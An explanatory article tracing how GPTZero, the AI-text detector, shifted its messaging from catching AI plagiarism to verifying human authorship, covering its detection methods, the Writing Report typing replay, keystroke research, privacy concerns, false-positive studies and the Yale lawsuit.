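# GPTZero's shift from catching AI cheating to verifying human authorship

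## What did GPTZero say it was for, and how did that change?

GPTZero is a company based in New York and Toronto that makes an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a finished text. Edward Tian, then a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton University, released the first version online on January 2, 2023, about a month after OpenAI made its chatbot ChatGPT free to the public. The company has since added other products, including one that replays how a writer typed a document. In June 2026 it agreed to join Superhuman, the writing-software company formerly named Grammarly.

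Tian spent the autumn of 2022 at Princeton studying how to detect text from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. He built GPTZero in three days over the winter break, with help from a coding assistant that ran on GPT-3, according to Michigan Public's *This 22-year-old is trying to save us from ChatGPT*, an NPR story from January 2023. The name refers to how much GPT was involved in a text, starting from "zero involvement". He expected a few dozen users, but more than 30,000 people tried it within a week, according to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app*, another NPR story, and the site crashed.

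### How the first detector worked

The first version relied mainly on two measures, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how well a language model could have predicted the words of a text. The software runs the text through a model similar to ChatGPT and finds the probability of each word, given the words before it. For n words with probabilities p1 to pn, perplexity is (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n). If each word in a four-word sentence had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Replacing the last word with one that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 17.

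In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian illustrated perplexity with the opening "Hi there, I am an AI". Continuing with "assistant" keeps perplexity low, while "potato" raises it and makes a human author more likely. He said a text with a perplexity above roughly 85 was more likely to have been written by a person.

Burstiness is how much perplexity varies over a document. A passage whose sentences score 20, 22 and 19 has low burstiness, and one whose sentences score 12, 95 and 30 has high burstiness. Tian reasoned that people vary their sentences and word choice as they write, whereas a model picks every word by the same rule. A BuzzFeed News reporter tried the tool on half of the article they were writing and got a perplexity of 39 and a burstiness of 387. The tool correctly labelled the text as probably human, presumably because of its burstiness, since a perplexity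 of 39 is well below Tian's rough threshold. The method's weakness is that a person who writes plainly and evenly will score low on both measures.

According to its support page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023. It replaced them with deep learning, in which a neural network trains on texts known to be written by humans or by AI and learns its own ways to tell them apart.

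*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which compares four detectors including GPTZero, defines two kinds of error that any detector can make. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI-written, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it labels as human-written. Recall is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches, or one minus the false negative rate.

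In February 2023, Tian said his updated model was 99 percent accurate on human text and 85 percent accurate on AI text, the journalist Lall (2023) reported in *Right now, it's hard to rely on apps*. At those rates, a school that scanned 1,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag ten of them. If it scanned 1,000 essays by ChatGPT, it would catch 850, a recall of 85 percent, and miss 150. Lall then gave the tool a sonnet that ChatGPT had written, and the tool labeled it "likely to be written entirely by a human", a false negative. She had got the same result three weeks earlier.

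### The first slogans

Tian launched GPTZero with a narrow pitch, tweeting that his app could "quickly and efficiently detect whether an essay is ChatGPT or human written", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Student creates app that detects ChatGPT texts* (2023). The word "essay" suggests a classroom, and NPR gave his motive as fighting a rise in AI plagiarism. But he also tweeted that "we as humans deserve to know", and in the same NPR story he described GPTZero as a push against AI as a "black box". He told Planet Money, NPR's economics programme, that he built the app first for transparency and second to identify and encourage originality in human writing. He opposed the ban on ChatGPT that New York City's schools had just announced, and said GPTZero was "not meant to be a tool to stop these technologies from being used".

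Some people took it differently. The Daily Beast's *A College Kid Built an App That Sniffs Out Text* ran under the label "Bot cop". BuzzFeed News found adults on Twitter praising Tian, while others, mostly teenagers, called him a "narc".

Tian began to soften GPTZero's verdicts almost immediately. The beta had judged text only as a whole. The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism* reported that his small team released GPTZeroX on January 15, which highlighted the phrases and sentences that a model had probably written. In an early 2023 interview, Toronto Life's *These technologies are brilliant, but we need safeguards against them*, Tian said teachers wanted help to "start conversations with students" and that the tool was no longer a "black-and-white detector".

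The website's tagline changed too. Lall wrote in February 2023 that GPTZero "used to have the tagline: Detect AI Plagiarism. Accurately" and had replaced it with "Humans Deserve the Truth". The order is uncertain because it rests on her observation, and the second tagline is close to what Tian had tweeted at launch. If she is right, the company dropped plagiarism from its tagline within about seven weeks of launch.

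GPTZero's lasting slogan came in May 2023, along with its first outside funding. In a May 10 press release announcing the $3.5 million, GPTZero (2023) quoted Tian: "This is no longer about just detecting the AI. It's about preserving what's human." At about the same time, Tian wrote in *Schools Out*, a newsletter post, that the mission "has been the same since day one" and gave it as "Preserving what's human in an AI world". The two statements are in tension, because Tian acknowledged a change in the first and denied it in the second. His comments to reporters in January make the second statement defensible as an account of his motives, but it is harder to defend as an account of what he was offering the public.

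### From Origin to Writing Replay

Origin, a Chrome browser extension, accompanied the new slogan. GPTZero first pitched it for use in journalism. The May press release described a tool for judging where the information in a text came from, with plans to check facts and verify citations to build a "humanprint" for information. Tian told Fast Company Middle East that his investors wanted "a journalism-use case", with GPTZero as "a filter for the internet".

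By the summer, the name Origin referred to something different. The Daily Princetonian described it as a feature that let students record their whole writing process and show a video as "human-print" proof that they had not used AI. In that interview, Tian said detection is "like a scan where the algorithm predicts", while the new "verification tool" reports on "the actual writing process". The paper gave false positives as the reason for building it. The feature, introduced about half a year after GPTZero's launch and three years before the sale to Superhuman, grew into what GPTZero now sells as the Writing Report, a form of process evidence, meaning a record of how a text was written.

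Over the next two years the company described its purpose in several ways, sometimes within one document. Announcing a $10 million funding round in June 2024, GPTZero (2024) quoted Tian as having supported millions of people "in identifying AI" and as now committed to helping them "transparently interact with AI". That September, the press release for its authorship tools (GPTZero, 2024) quoted Tian on "our mission to preserve what's human", but elsewhere described the mission as delivering "precise detection and technological guardrails for responsible AI usage". The release also contrasted GPTZero with detectors made by "companies that profit off AI usage, like OpenAI and Grammarly", a comparison that later became less convincing. In GPTZero's undated job advert, *Data Scientist (Senior)*, the mission is to "restore information quality and transparency on the internet". Alex Cui, GPTZero's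 co-founder and chief technology officer, told the technology publisher HackerNoon that the mission was "to build the verification layer for the internet".

The Chrome extension's names are a better record of the change than GPTZero's mission statements, because shoppers need to understand from the name what the product does. In May 2024 GPTZero still listed it as "Origin by GPTZero - ChatGPT and AI Detector", although the description already offered writers a way to "prove they created their own work". By February 2025 GPTZero had renamed it "AI Detector and Human Writing Verifier", over the heading "Prove Your Authorship and Detect AI". Verification was most prominent in the branding then, but in December 2025 GPTZero was calling the extension "AI Detection & Writing Tools for Google Docs". The *GPTZero* listing on ExtLens, a site that tracks browser extensions, shows the present name,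 "AI Detection & Writing Replay", on the version of March 17, 2026.

Detection appears in all four names and comes first in the last three. "Replay" also replaced "Verifier". The new word implies that the tool shows footage and leaves viewers to reach their own conclusion about the author, instead of providing one.

GPTZero also changed how it described its role in classrooms. As early as autumn 2023, Tian titled a section of a post about a partnership with a teachers' union "Collaborating Not Catching". In spring 2025, he wrote in *How GPTZero Can Create a Culture of Trust in the Classroom* that the company was building tools "not to 'catch students out'" and that "the goal isn't surveillance – it's collaboration". This language is very different from the earlier "Detect AI Plagiarism. Accurately", though teachers could still use the same scan to catch students.

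### Verdicts, band-aids and policemen

When GPTZero announced in June 2026 that it would join Superhuman, it described a future "where authenticity isn't a finite verdict" but something people carry with them wherever they read and write. It said that it had started with AI detection and grown into an "authenticity suite", that its mission "stays the same", and that nothing would change for daily users. The Next Web's *A Princeton grad's $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* (2026) reports that Tian gave reporters a similar account. He said GPTZero "started with the mission of preserving what's human" and that its new goal was to preserve critical thinking.

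Tian went further in an interview with the magazine Fortune that October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*, reports that he called AI detection an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing, even though his detector had brought the company 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue. Tian traced those questions to John McPhee, the New Yorker writer who taught him at Princeton and who held that writing is as much about editing as about the final text. The article's title rejects the "Bot cop" label of January 2023 and is consistent with Tian's statement then that he did not want to stop people using AI. CFi.CN's *普林斯顿麦菲门生弃记者梦 打造GPTZero AI检测生意* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the interview, adds that the founders want people to discuss a text's quality, source and authenticity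 as well as whether AI generated it.

In November 2026, GPTZero's home page did not yet reflect the interview. GPTZero still called its product an "AI detector made to Preserve What's Human" and led with the accuracy of its detection. Further down, in the FAQ, it said that results "should not be used to punish or as the final verdict".

### Did the mission change?

It depends on which of three things one means by the mission, and they moved at different times.

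Between January and May 2023, GPTZero's stated purpose changed from spotting ChatGPT essays to preserving what is human, and every later version is a variation on that or on transparency. The June 2026 language about verdicts was hardly a change of direction, since Tian had disowned the "black-and-white detector" more than three years earlier. Still, the company's claim that its purpose has stayed constant is weaker than it sounds, because "preserving what's human" is broad enough to cover a plagiarism scanner, a typing recorder or a citation checker, and it is hard to think of a product decision that would have contradicted it.

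The product changed more, as GPTZero added new tools. It introduced evidence of the writing process in mid-2023 and expanded this into a full set of authorship tools in September 2024. By 2026 the company also sold checks for invented citations and a feature that flags AI content in social feeds. None of these additions replaced the detector, which is built into the Writing Report.

The range of intended customers widened the most. At first they were teachers, 33,000 of whom had joined the waiting list for an educators' version by the time Tian spoke to Toronto Life. Newsrooms followed in May 2023. AI companies came later because, as Tian explains in *Why the world needs more human writers*, they pay people to write training data and need to filter out the writers who hand in ChatGPT's work. The home page now also lists publishers, recruiters and marketers. Schools remained central, though,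 and the December 2025 extension was "custom built for teachers, students, and researchers".

The more interesting change in that list is the student's role. In January 2023, other people pasted students' essays into GPTZero. From that summer, students were also users, with a reason to install it before anyone had accused them. If GPTZero shifted from catching cheats to verifying authors, it did so with this change, because of worry about false positives.

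### Did GPTZero promise to certify human writing?

The Daily Princetonian reported in summer 2023 that GPTZero aimed to "provide authentication to certify the originality of human text". A promise to certify that a person wrote a text would be the strongest version of the new message, but this wording is the reporter's paraphrase of Tian. In the passages the paper quotes directly, he speaks only of a "verification tool" and a "writing report". On this evidence alone, the promise seems to be the reporter's interpretation.

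But the company used the word itself a few months later. In autumn 2023, Tian wrote in *GPTZero Partners with American Federation of Teachers (AFT)* that the Writing Report would let students show that their work was their own and obtain "a certification of human authenticity on typing patterns". GPTZero's chief executive was therefore offering certification to a union with more than a million members, though the offer was somewhat limited because it tied the certificate to how the student typed.

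GPTZero's wording later became more careful. In the September 2024 release, it said the reports "help writers validate their authenticity". In the June 2026 statement, it said replays help teachers and students "prove their work process", and that November its home page offered "video proof of the writing process". The last two claims are about the process, so a reader still has to infer who the author was.

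## How does GPTZero try to show that a person wrote a text?

GPTZero's main evidence of human authorship is the Writing Report, which lets a reader watch how a document was written. The software records the writing process differently depending on where the person writes.

Google Docs keeps a detailed revision history of every document, and GPTZero's browser extension turns that history into a replay. According to Rashid's post on GPTZero's blog, *Best Writing Replay Tool for Educators and Reviewers*, James Somers worked out how to read the history in 2014, before ChatGPT existed, for his own extension, Draftback. According to GPTZero's support site, a person needs the extension and permission to edit the document to open a report. A teacher who has both can presumably open a report on a student who has never installed GPTZero.

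GPTZero's own editor records the writing as it happens. On other sites, such as Canvas, Notion and Substack, the writer turns on the recorder in GPTZero's extension, and it stays on until they turn it off. According to GPTZero's *Writing Replay Anywhere FAQ*, from May 2026, the extension logs insertions, deletions and pastes in order, along with the page's title and address. It uploads them a few seconds after the writer stops typing.

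### What the report contains

The replay compresses a writing session into about a minute, and viewers can also step through it edit by edit. A timeline marks the sessions and pastes. Large pastes appear as spikes, and each has a card that shows the editor's name, the length of the paste and a preview of its text. If several people worked on the document, the viewer can switch between them. The demonstration on GPTZero's product page shows a 241-word business essay under Tian's name, with a record of 34 minutes of writing, 271 edits and one paste.

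The typing analysis scores how natural the typing looks, based on the rhythm of pauses, bursts and corrections. According to Barlow in *Alternatives to Draftback Chrome Extension*, GPTZero trained the algorithm on millions of documents and also runs its AI detector on large pastes. Thomas explains in *Which Autotyper Detection Software Is Best?* that a document is labeled "Natural" only if the typing looks human and there is no "unnatural copy-and-paste activity". A student who types normally could therefore lose the label because of a paste.

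A chat feature called Investigate answers questions about the history, such as what changed at the last minute. A chatbot generates these answers from the record, so a teacher would still need to check them against the replay. The student can share the report as a link or a PDF. Deleting the link blanks the report for anyone viewing it, but the student can't withdraw a PDF that someone has already downloaded.

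GPTZero announced many of these features in September 2024, when it launched its authorship tools. It listed editing time, the number of editors, paste history, video playback and shareable reports, with AI detection built in. Viewers had to review the typing in the video themselves. The typing score seems to have come in 2025, when Barlow described it, and the Chrome Web Store page for GPTZero's *AI Detection & Writing Replay* still listed it as new in June 2026. The 2024 list also did not include the chat or recording on other sites.

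The score added a judgment to what had been a replay tool. Rashid writes that a replay tool "lets you be the judge" and makes no judgment itself, but then lists whether the typing "feels natural or unnatural" among the things GPTZero's report shows. A teacher will probably see that judgment before watching much of the video.

### An essay with one large paste

Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay in Google Docs over three evenings. On Monday she types 400 words in 50 minutes. On Tuesday she pastes in 300 words and spends ten minutes changing a few of them. On Wednesday she types the last 300 words and rewrites her introduction.

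The report would show three sessions and a spike on Tuesday, with the pasted passage on a card under her name. GPTZero would run its detector on the passage, and its typing analysis might rate the document lower because of the paste. The teacher could reasonably conclude that about 700 words were typed and 300 were added all at once.

The report does not show where those 300 words came from. They could be from ChatGPT, or they could be a long quotation, which the teacher can check against its source. The student may have drafted the passage in another program, which Young (2024), in *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories*, gives as an example of innocent behaviour that looks suspicious. If she kept the other file, its history might show where the passage came from. She may also have dictated the passage into her phone and copied the text across, in which case there may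 be no earlier history. Scanning the pasted text with an AI detector doesn't resolve this, because the scan carries the same risk of a false positive as any other. GPTZero advises that a large unexplained paste is "worth a conversation", which seems right.

The record shows that someone using the student's account typed the 700 words. It is usually safe to assume this was the student, but the record doesn't directly show whether she composed the sentences or copied them from another screen. If the video shows her abandoning an argument halfway through and rebuilding two paragraphs around a new one, she probably wasn't copying. Steady typing from the first line to the last is more ambiguous, since some people do write that way.

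### Can software tell composing from copying?

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (March 2026), Condrey tried to distinguish composing from copying by linking pauses to the difficulty of the content. People who are composing should slow down before difficult words because they are still working out what to write, while the speed of copying should depend mostly on the physical act of typing.

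Condrey's measure, the cognitive load correlation, compares a score for how complex or unexpected each word is with the length of the pause before it. The software ranks the words on both and calculates Spearman's correlation. If no ranks are tied, this is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. For example, five words ordered from most to least predictable might follow pauses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9 seconds. The pauses rank 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 10, and ρ is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the pauses lengthened in exactly the order of difficulty, and 0 would mean no relationship.

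Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The composing figures come from a set of ten writers and a corpus of essays by 4,971 people, while the copying figures come from other datasets, including one of 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. Differences in the people and their tasks could account for some of the gap. Condrey calls for a study in which the same people both compose and copy.

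He also trained a classifier on the 4,971 writers, using seven features of their typing, and reports an AUC of 0.83, which means that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen genuine session above a randomly chosen non-genuine one 83 percent of the time. But the two most useful features were how varied the timing was and how closely each interval resembled the one before. Neither measured the link between pauses and difficulty, so the 0.83 is not strong evidence for the paper's main idea. Condrey also has a commercial interest in the result, because he works for Writerslogic, a company, and the paper proposes a system for verifying authorship with this measure.

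Copying is harder to detect in exams that disable pasting, because anyone who brings in outside text has to type it. In the 2025 conference paper *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues studied one such exam, the English test that their employer, Duolingo, gives to people at home. They used 12,000 responses in which reviewers had confirmed outside help and 126,000 from test takers with no known violations. Their best model had an AUC of 0.95. When set to flag 1 percent of honest responses, it caught 41 percent of the copied ones.

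Their simplest model, which used only summary statistics, had an AUC of 0.85, close to Condrey's, but caught only 11 percent at the same threshold. An AUC in the 0.80s can therefore sound impressive even when the model is of little use for deciding about one person. The Writing Report might do better, because an essay written over several evenings gives software much more data than these five-minute responses. However, the 97 percent recall that Thomas gives for GPTZero comes from the company's own test and is for detecting records faked with software, which is a different problem.

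The error rate in Duolingo's data also varied by region. Out of every 1,000 apparently honest test takers from each region, the model would wrongly flag about 28 from Eastern Asia and about 2 from Northern America. Niu and colleagues describe the differences as small, which is fair for the shares correctly cleared, 97.2 and 99.8 percent, but an honest test taker from Eastern Asia was about twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Some of those flagged may have been copying without getting caught, which would shrink the gap. Condrey cites a more encouraging 2024 journal article by Jiang and colleagues, which found negligible differences between most demographic groups in large writing assessments and small differences by gender.

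### What happens when a person checks the score

GPTZero leaves the decision to the teacher, and Duolingo also sends its flags to human reviewers. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested that safeguard by attaching fake copying alerts to 170 exam sessions that had already passed review. The reviewers, who didn't know about the experiment, upheld about half of the fake alerts.

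Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines. It removed irregular typing from the list of suspicious behaviours and told reviewers to uphold an alert only if they saw something suspicious on video. In a second batch of 170 sessions, reviewers upheld 29 percent. Under the old guidelines, they had also rejected an estimated 68 percent of fake alerts about Western test takers but only 18 percent of those about Chinese test takers, although each group had fewer than 30 people.

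The reviewers were trained and had a recording of the person at the keyboard. A teacher who sees an "Unnatural" label has only the replay, and the label may well influence how they interpret it.

Comparing a student's report with their earlier ones may not solve this problem. Tian, in *How Testing Our Own Writing Patterns Is Helping Us Preserve What’s Human*, calls a person's writing rhythm "a signature as distinctive as a fingerprint", but Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, give reason to doubt this. They followed 423 American middle-school students through 8,576 writing sessions in Google Docs, and most of the 41 measures they analysed showed no detectable consistency within the same student. The exceptions were mainly small-scale timings, such as pauses within words, which may help to identify a typist but reveal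 much less about whether the typist was composing. A student who revises far less than usual may simply have had a different assignment.

Ordinary writers also work in very different ways. In his post, Tian describes GPTZero's staff recording themselves writing at a company retreat. One colleague's replay showed "clean, linear progress", while Tian's was full of deletions and restructuring.

### Privacy

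Many writing teachers object to process records, however accurate they are. Leonardo Flores, an English professor at Appalachian State University, told Young that tracking "inserts suspicion into everything". Kofi Adisa, who teaches English at Howard Community College, wrote that as a student he would have felt too self-conscious to write while being tracked. Anna Mills of the College of Marin uses process tracking and lets her students opt out. None had, and she wondered whether they feared that asking would look suspicious. Such a fear would have made the choice less free. Potkalitsky, in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, credits Mills with giving students control over their reports but worries that her approach could make the infrastructure of surveillance seem normal.

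According to GPTZero, only the user who made a recording can see it unless they share the link, and users can delete recordings at any time. If the user was not signed in, the company deletes the recording after 30 days. GPTZero says that it does not capture passwords, other tabs or typing on unsupported sites, and that staff look at recordings only for support requests, abuse investigations or legal reasons.

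These protections are useful but leave gaps. They apply to recordings made on other sites, but in Google Docs anyone with the extension and editing rights can open the report. GPTZero updated its Chrome Web Store listing in June 2026. The listing's data declaration includes identifying, payment and login information but not typing, although the company's FAQ from three weeks earlier describes uploading typing data continuously. Typing data can also identify people. Niu and colleagues used keystrokes alone to recognise the same person across two exams, matching 73 percent of pairs with a false match rate of 1 percent. Their method required precise timings for individual keys, and GPTZero's FAQ doesn't specify how precisely its recorder logs time.

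GPTZero's answers don't address Flores's objection, which is about the relationship between teacher and student. A student who owns the recording can still feel that the teacher expects to see it.

### Writers who type differently

Any score for natural typing depends on whose typing the developers treated as natural. Condrey says his own method might fail for many people, including slow typists, children, older people, people writing in a second language and people with motor impairments. Screen readers and eye-gaze keyboards add delays unrelated to thought, and stress also changes typing. He recommends measuring each person against their own baseline and offering alternatives such as an oral defence, with no penalty for anyone who declines tracking. In *Analysing writing processes of people with language, mental, cognitive or physical disorders*, Van Waes, Wengelin and Henriksson (2023)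 introduced a collection of studies on people with dyslexia, hearing loss and other conditions, which they said only partly closed the gap in research on these writers.

GPTZero reports that its AI detector produced no false positives on 10,402 student essays, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. But the company's product page has no equivalent breakdown for the typing score, so a student who has a tremor or uses a screen reader cannot tell from the page how often the software mislabels people like them.

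### Does the report certify anything?

The Writing Report gives the student a replay, a timeline, a typing score and a link, but no certificate of human authorship. Whoever opens the link decides how much the evidence shows. GPTZero describes the report inconsistently. In its FAQ for recording on other sites, it promises a replay that "proves you wrote your draft yourself", and its product page has the heading "Typing patterns don't lie". Further down the same page, GPTZero calls the report "evidence of process, not a verdict". Only this last description fits the research on telling composing from copying.

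## Does the new message answer the worry about false accusations?

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran seven AI detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023). The same detectors classified essays by American eighth-graders with nearly perfect accuracy, as Davalos and Yin (2024) noted in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and phrases, so the software rated their essays as predictable. James Zou, the study's senior author, urged people to be "very cautious about using any of these detectors in classroom settings", Optics & Photonics News reported.

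GPTZero replied that October with a post by Alex Adam and Alex Cui called *ESL Bias in AI Detection is an Outdated Narrative* (ESL means English as a second language). The company had just replaced perplexity and burstiness with a trained neural network, so the title had some basis. According to Pangram, a competitor, GPTZero has reported a false positive rate of 1.1 percent on the TOEFL essays, or one essay in 91. Pangram adds that GPTZero marked another six essays, or 6.6 percent, as "Possible AI content". A suspicious teacher might treat that label much like a finding that the student used AI.

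Davalos and Yin, writing for Bloomberg Businessweek, ran GPTZero and a rival, Copyleaks, on 500 essays that applicants had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The two services falsely flagged 1 to 2 percent of them, sometimes rating them as almost certainly AI-written. The reporters also interviewed students whose teachers had accused them of using AI. Moira Olmsted, who was training to be a teacher at Central Methodist University, received a zero after a detector, which she says was Turnitin, flagged a reading summary. She explained that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way, and she got the grade changed, but her teacher warned that another flag would count as plagiarism. After that she recorded her screen while she wrote and kept a history of her changes in Google Docs, which gave her much of what GPTZero's Writing Report now offers.

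### The Yale lawsuit

Thierry Rignol's dispute with the Yale School of Management involved a GPTZero scan. Rignol, a French entrepreneur in the school's executive MBA programme, handed in a 30-page final exam in May 2024, while most of his classmates wrote closer to 20, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2025). The exam rules prohibited AI. A teaching assistant flagged only his exam out of 72, and a professor then ran it through GPTZero, which rated several answers as probably AI-written.

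eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the professor had other grounds too. One answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question, and Rignol did relatively badly on the question where AI tools helped least. Rignol says he wrote his exam answers himself and that GPTZero is biased against non-native speakers like him.

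Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word file behind his PDF. He had used Apple Pages, but he did not make this clear until his hearing that November. He sent the Pages file an hour after the hearing, and when the committee asked to examine his laptop, he suggested doing it the following week. That evening the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming", and Yale suspended him for a year without yet having ruled on whether he used AI. It later decided he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

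Rignol sued in February 2025. That May, Judge Sarah Russell refused to let him return and graduate with his class because he had not shown that waiting would cause him irreparable harm. In November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and 125 docket entries and was still far from trial.

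The scan was one piece of evidence among several and no trial has tested it, so the case is not a proven false positive. Yale first punished Rignol for how he responded to requests for his source file. One judge was unsympathetic, asking whether a cooperative person wouldn't simply have said that he used Pages. Still, the case shows that once a school expects a writing record, a student can get into serious trouble over the record before anyone decides whether he cheated.

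### How often does GPTZero flag human writing now?

GPTZero's current detector, version 5.0, is much better than the one in the Stanford study. GPTZero puts its false positive rate below 0.03 percent, and at 0.002 percent for texts longer than 300 words.

Suppose a group of universities scans 100,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10,000 and students wrote 90,000. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the low end of what Bloomberg found, the detector would flag 900 honest writers. At 0.03 percent, it would flag 27. If it catches 99 percent of the AI essays, about one flag in 12 would be wrong at the higher rate and about one in 370 at the lower.

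Those proportions depend heavily on how many students use AI. If 1,000 of the 100,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate and 99 percent recall would flag 990 of them and 990 honest essays. Half the accusations would be false, even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

The main support for the lower rate is a company test in which GPTZero flagged none of 10,402 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 as AI-written. In the same November 2026 tests, it also flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays.

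A detector that makes no errors in a test can still have a true error rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a share p of human essays, the chance that it makes no errors on n essays is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. For 10,402 essays the limit is about 0.03 percent, in line with GPTZero's claim. For the 914 essays by English learners it is about 0.3 percent, and for the 91 TOEFL essays it is about 3 percent. In the same post, GPTZero also reports no errors on 13,461 texts by second-language writers from five other collections, which lowers the limit for these writers to about 0.02 percent.

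These limits hold only for writing like that in the tests. The five collections included only texts of at least 300 words, so they provide little evidence about short answers. GPTZero set aside the 10,402 essays from a larger dataset, which suggests that it trained on the rest. Essays on unfamiliar assignments may be harder to classify.

The best outside evidence comes from essays that GPTZero is unlikely to have seen. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. They counted an essay as AI-generated only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They also found no sign that it made more errors on international applicants or applicants who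 had taken English tests. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the applications came from the programme, and the essays' age is more reliable evidence of who wrote them than any label.

By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3 percent of international applicants and 38.6 percent of domestic ones. It had rarely flagged either group before ChatGPT, so greater AI use among international applicants is a likelier explanation for the gap than bias, which many people would have assumed in 2023.

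### The Chicago Booth benchmark

An August 2025 study from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business was less favourable to GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from six genres, such as news, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching versions. They placed GPTZero in a second tier behind Pangram. GPTZero was better than its rival OriginalityAI at avoiding false positives, but they judged it unsuitable for passages under 50 words and vulnerable to "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get past detectors. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent or less without missing much AI text.

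GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had read the wrong field in its output. They used the average of the AI probabilities for individual sentences, but GPTZero produces a separate probability for the whole document. This could matter because a detector might give every sentence of an AI-written review a middling probability but give the whole review a high one. The review's sentence average could then match that of a human-written review with a few stock phrases. The researchers chose the best cutoff for each detector, which would correct for scores that were all too low or too high, but no cutoff can separate two texts with the same score.

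GPTZero then repeated the test with the label it shows users and reported one false positive among the 1,992 human passages, or 0.05 percent. It missed 52 of the 7,968 AI passages, for a recall of 99.3 percent. Pangram also had one false positive and missed 85 AI passages. The objection seems fair, but GPTZero also switched to a model from December 2025, months after the original study, so the new test doesn't show how much using the wrong field had mattered. The benchmark also has no student essays, so we can't infer much from either result about accuracy in classrooms.

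### Text that AI has edited

GPTZero counted the label "Lightly edited by AI" as AI when it scored its results on the Booth passages. That did no harm there because every passage was either fully human or fully generated. But for students, AI-edited text is probably now the larger source of disputes.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram on 642 abstracts of academic papers, including 306 from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero flagged none of the 306, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each of the 306. GPTZero flagged 115 of the new versions (37.6 percent), and Pangram flagged 64.4 percent.

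Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but the prompt asked the model to rewrite the text, make at least some changes, and make the prose sound more human. The result is therefore weak evidence about a student who only corrects grammar or punctuation. Davalos and Yin had earlier found that Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions barely affected detectors' scores, whereas asking it to "improve" an essay could change the result from fully human to fully AI.

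Whether those 115 flags are errors depends on the school's rules. If a school bans all AI rewriting, GPTZero was right to flag them and missed the other 191. If the school allows students to polish their own drafts with AI, all 115 could lead to false accusations, even though the detector correctly found traces of a model. Improving the detector cannot settle this, because the argument is about what counts as the student's own work. GPTZero has introduced an "AI Polished" label for human text that AI later improved, but it helps only if the teacher knows what it means and the school has decided whether polishing is allowed.

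A writing record helps more with false accusations than a better detection score would. If a student drafts an essay in Google Docs and then pastes in a polished version, the replay shows both, and her teacher can check whether the argument was already in the draft.

GPTZero also flagged 8.9 percent of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 1.1 percent in chemistry to 15.2 percent in political science and theology. The high rate in those fields seems more likely to come from scholars starting to use AI than from their writing style. Scores tended to rise with long words and academic vocabulary, but GPTZero flagged none of the 152 older abstracts from those fields.

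### What a "human" label is worth

A company that helps writers prove their authorship also needs to worry about its detector labeling AI-written essays as human, because a student can show that label to a teacher.

GPTZero claims more than 99 percent recall on text from the newest models. In the earlier example of 100,000 essays, 10,000 of them written by AI, 99 percent recall would mean labelling 100 AI essays as human, or about one in every 900 essays labelled human. At 50 percent recall, 5,000 AI essays would be labelled human, or about one in 19.

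In the study by Karr and colleagues, GPTZero missed 15.7 percent of the abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch for the older papers. If it did the same with student essays, it would label about 1,570 of the 10,000 as human. After the researchers ran all their AI versions through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, GPTZero missed about 96 percent, which would mean 9,600 essays. Students who let AI polish their own work would therefore be more likely to be caught than students who had AI write everything and then disguised it. The researchers tested only one humanizer, and detectors and humanizers both change quickly, but a "human" label is still poor proof of authorship when the writer had a reason to cheat.

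The Writing Report closes part of this gap because it shows when a student has pasted in an essay, even a humanized one.

### Who has to prove what?

Honest writers face fewer false flags than in 2023 because GPTZero built a better detector. The new message about authorship did not contribute to that. It offers a defence to people the detector still wrongly flags, but critics can fairly object that people only need a defence once they have been accused.

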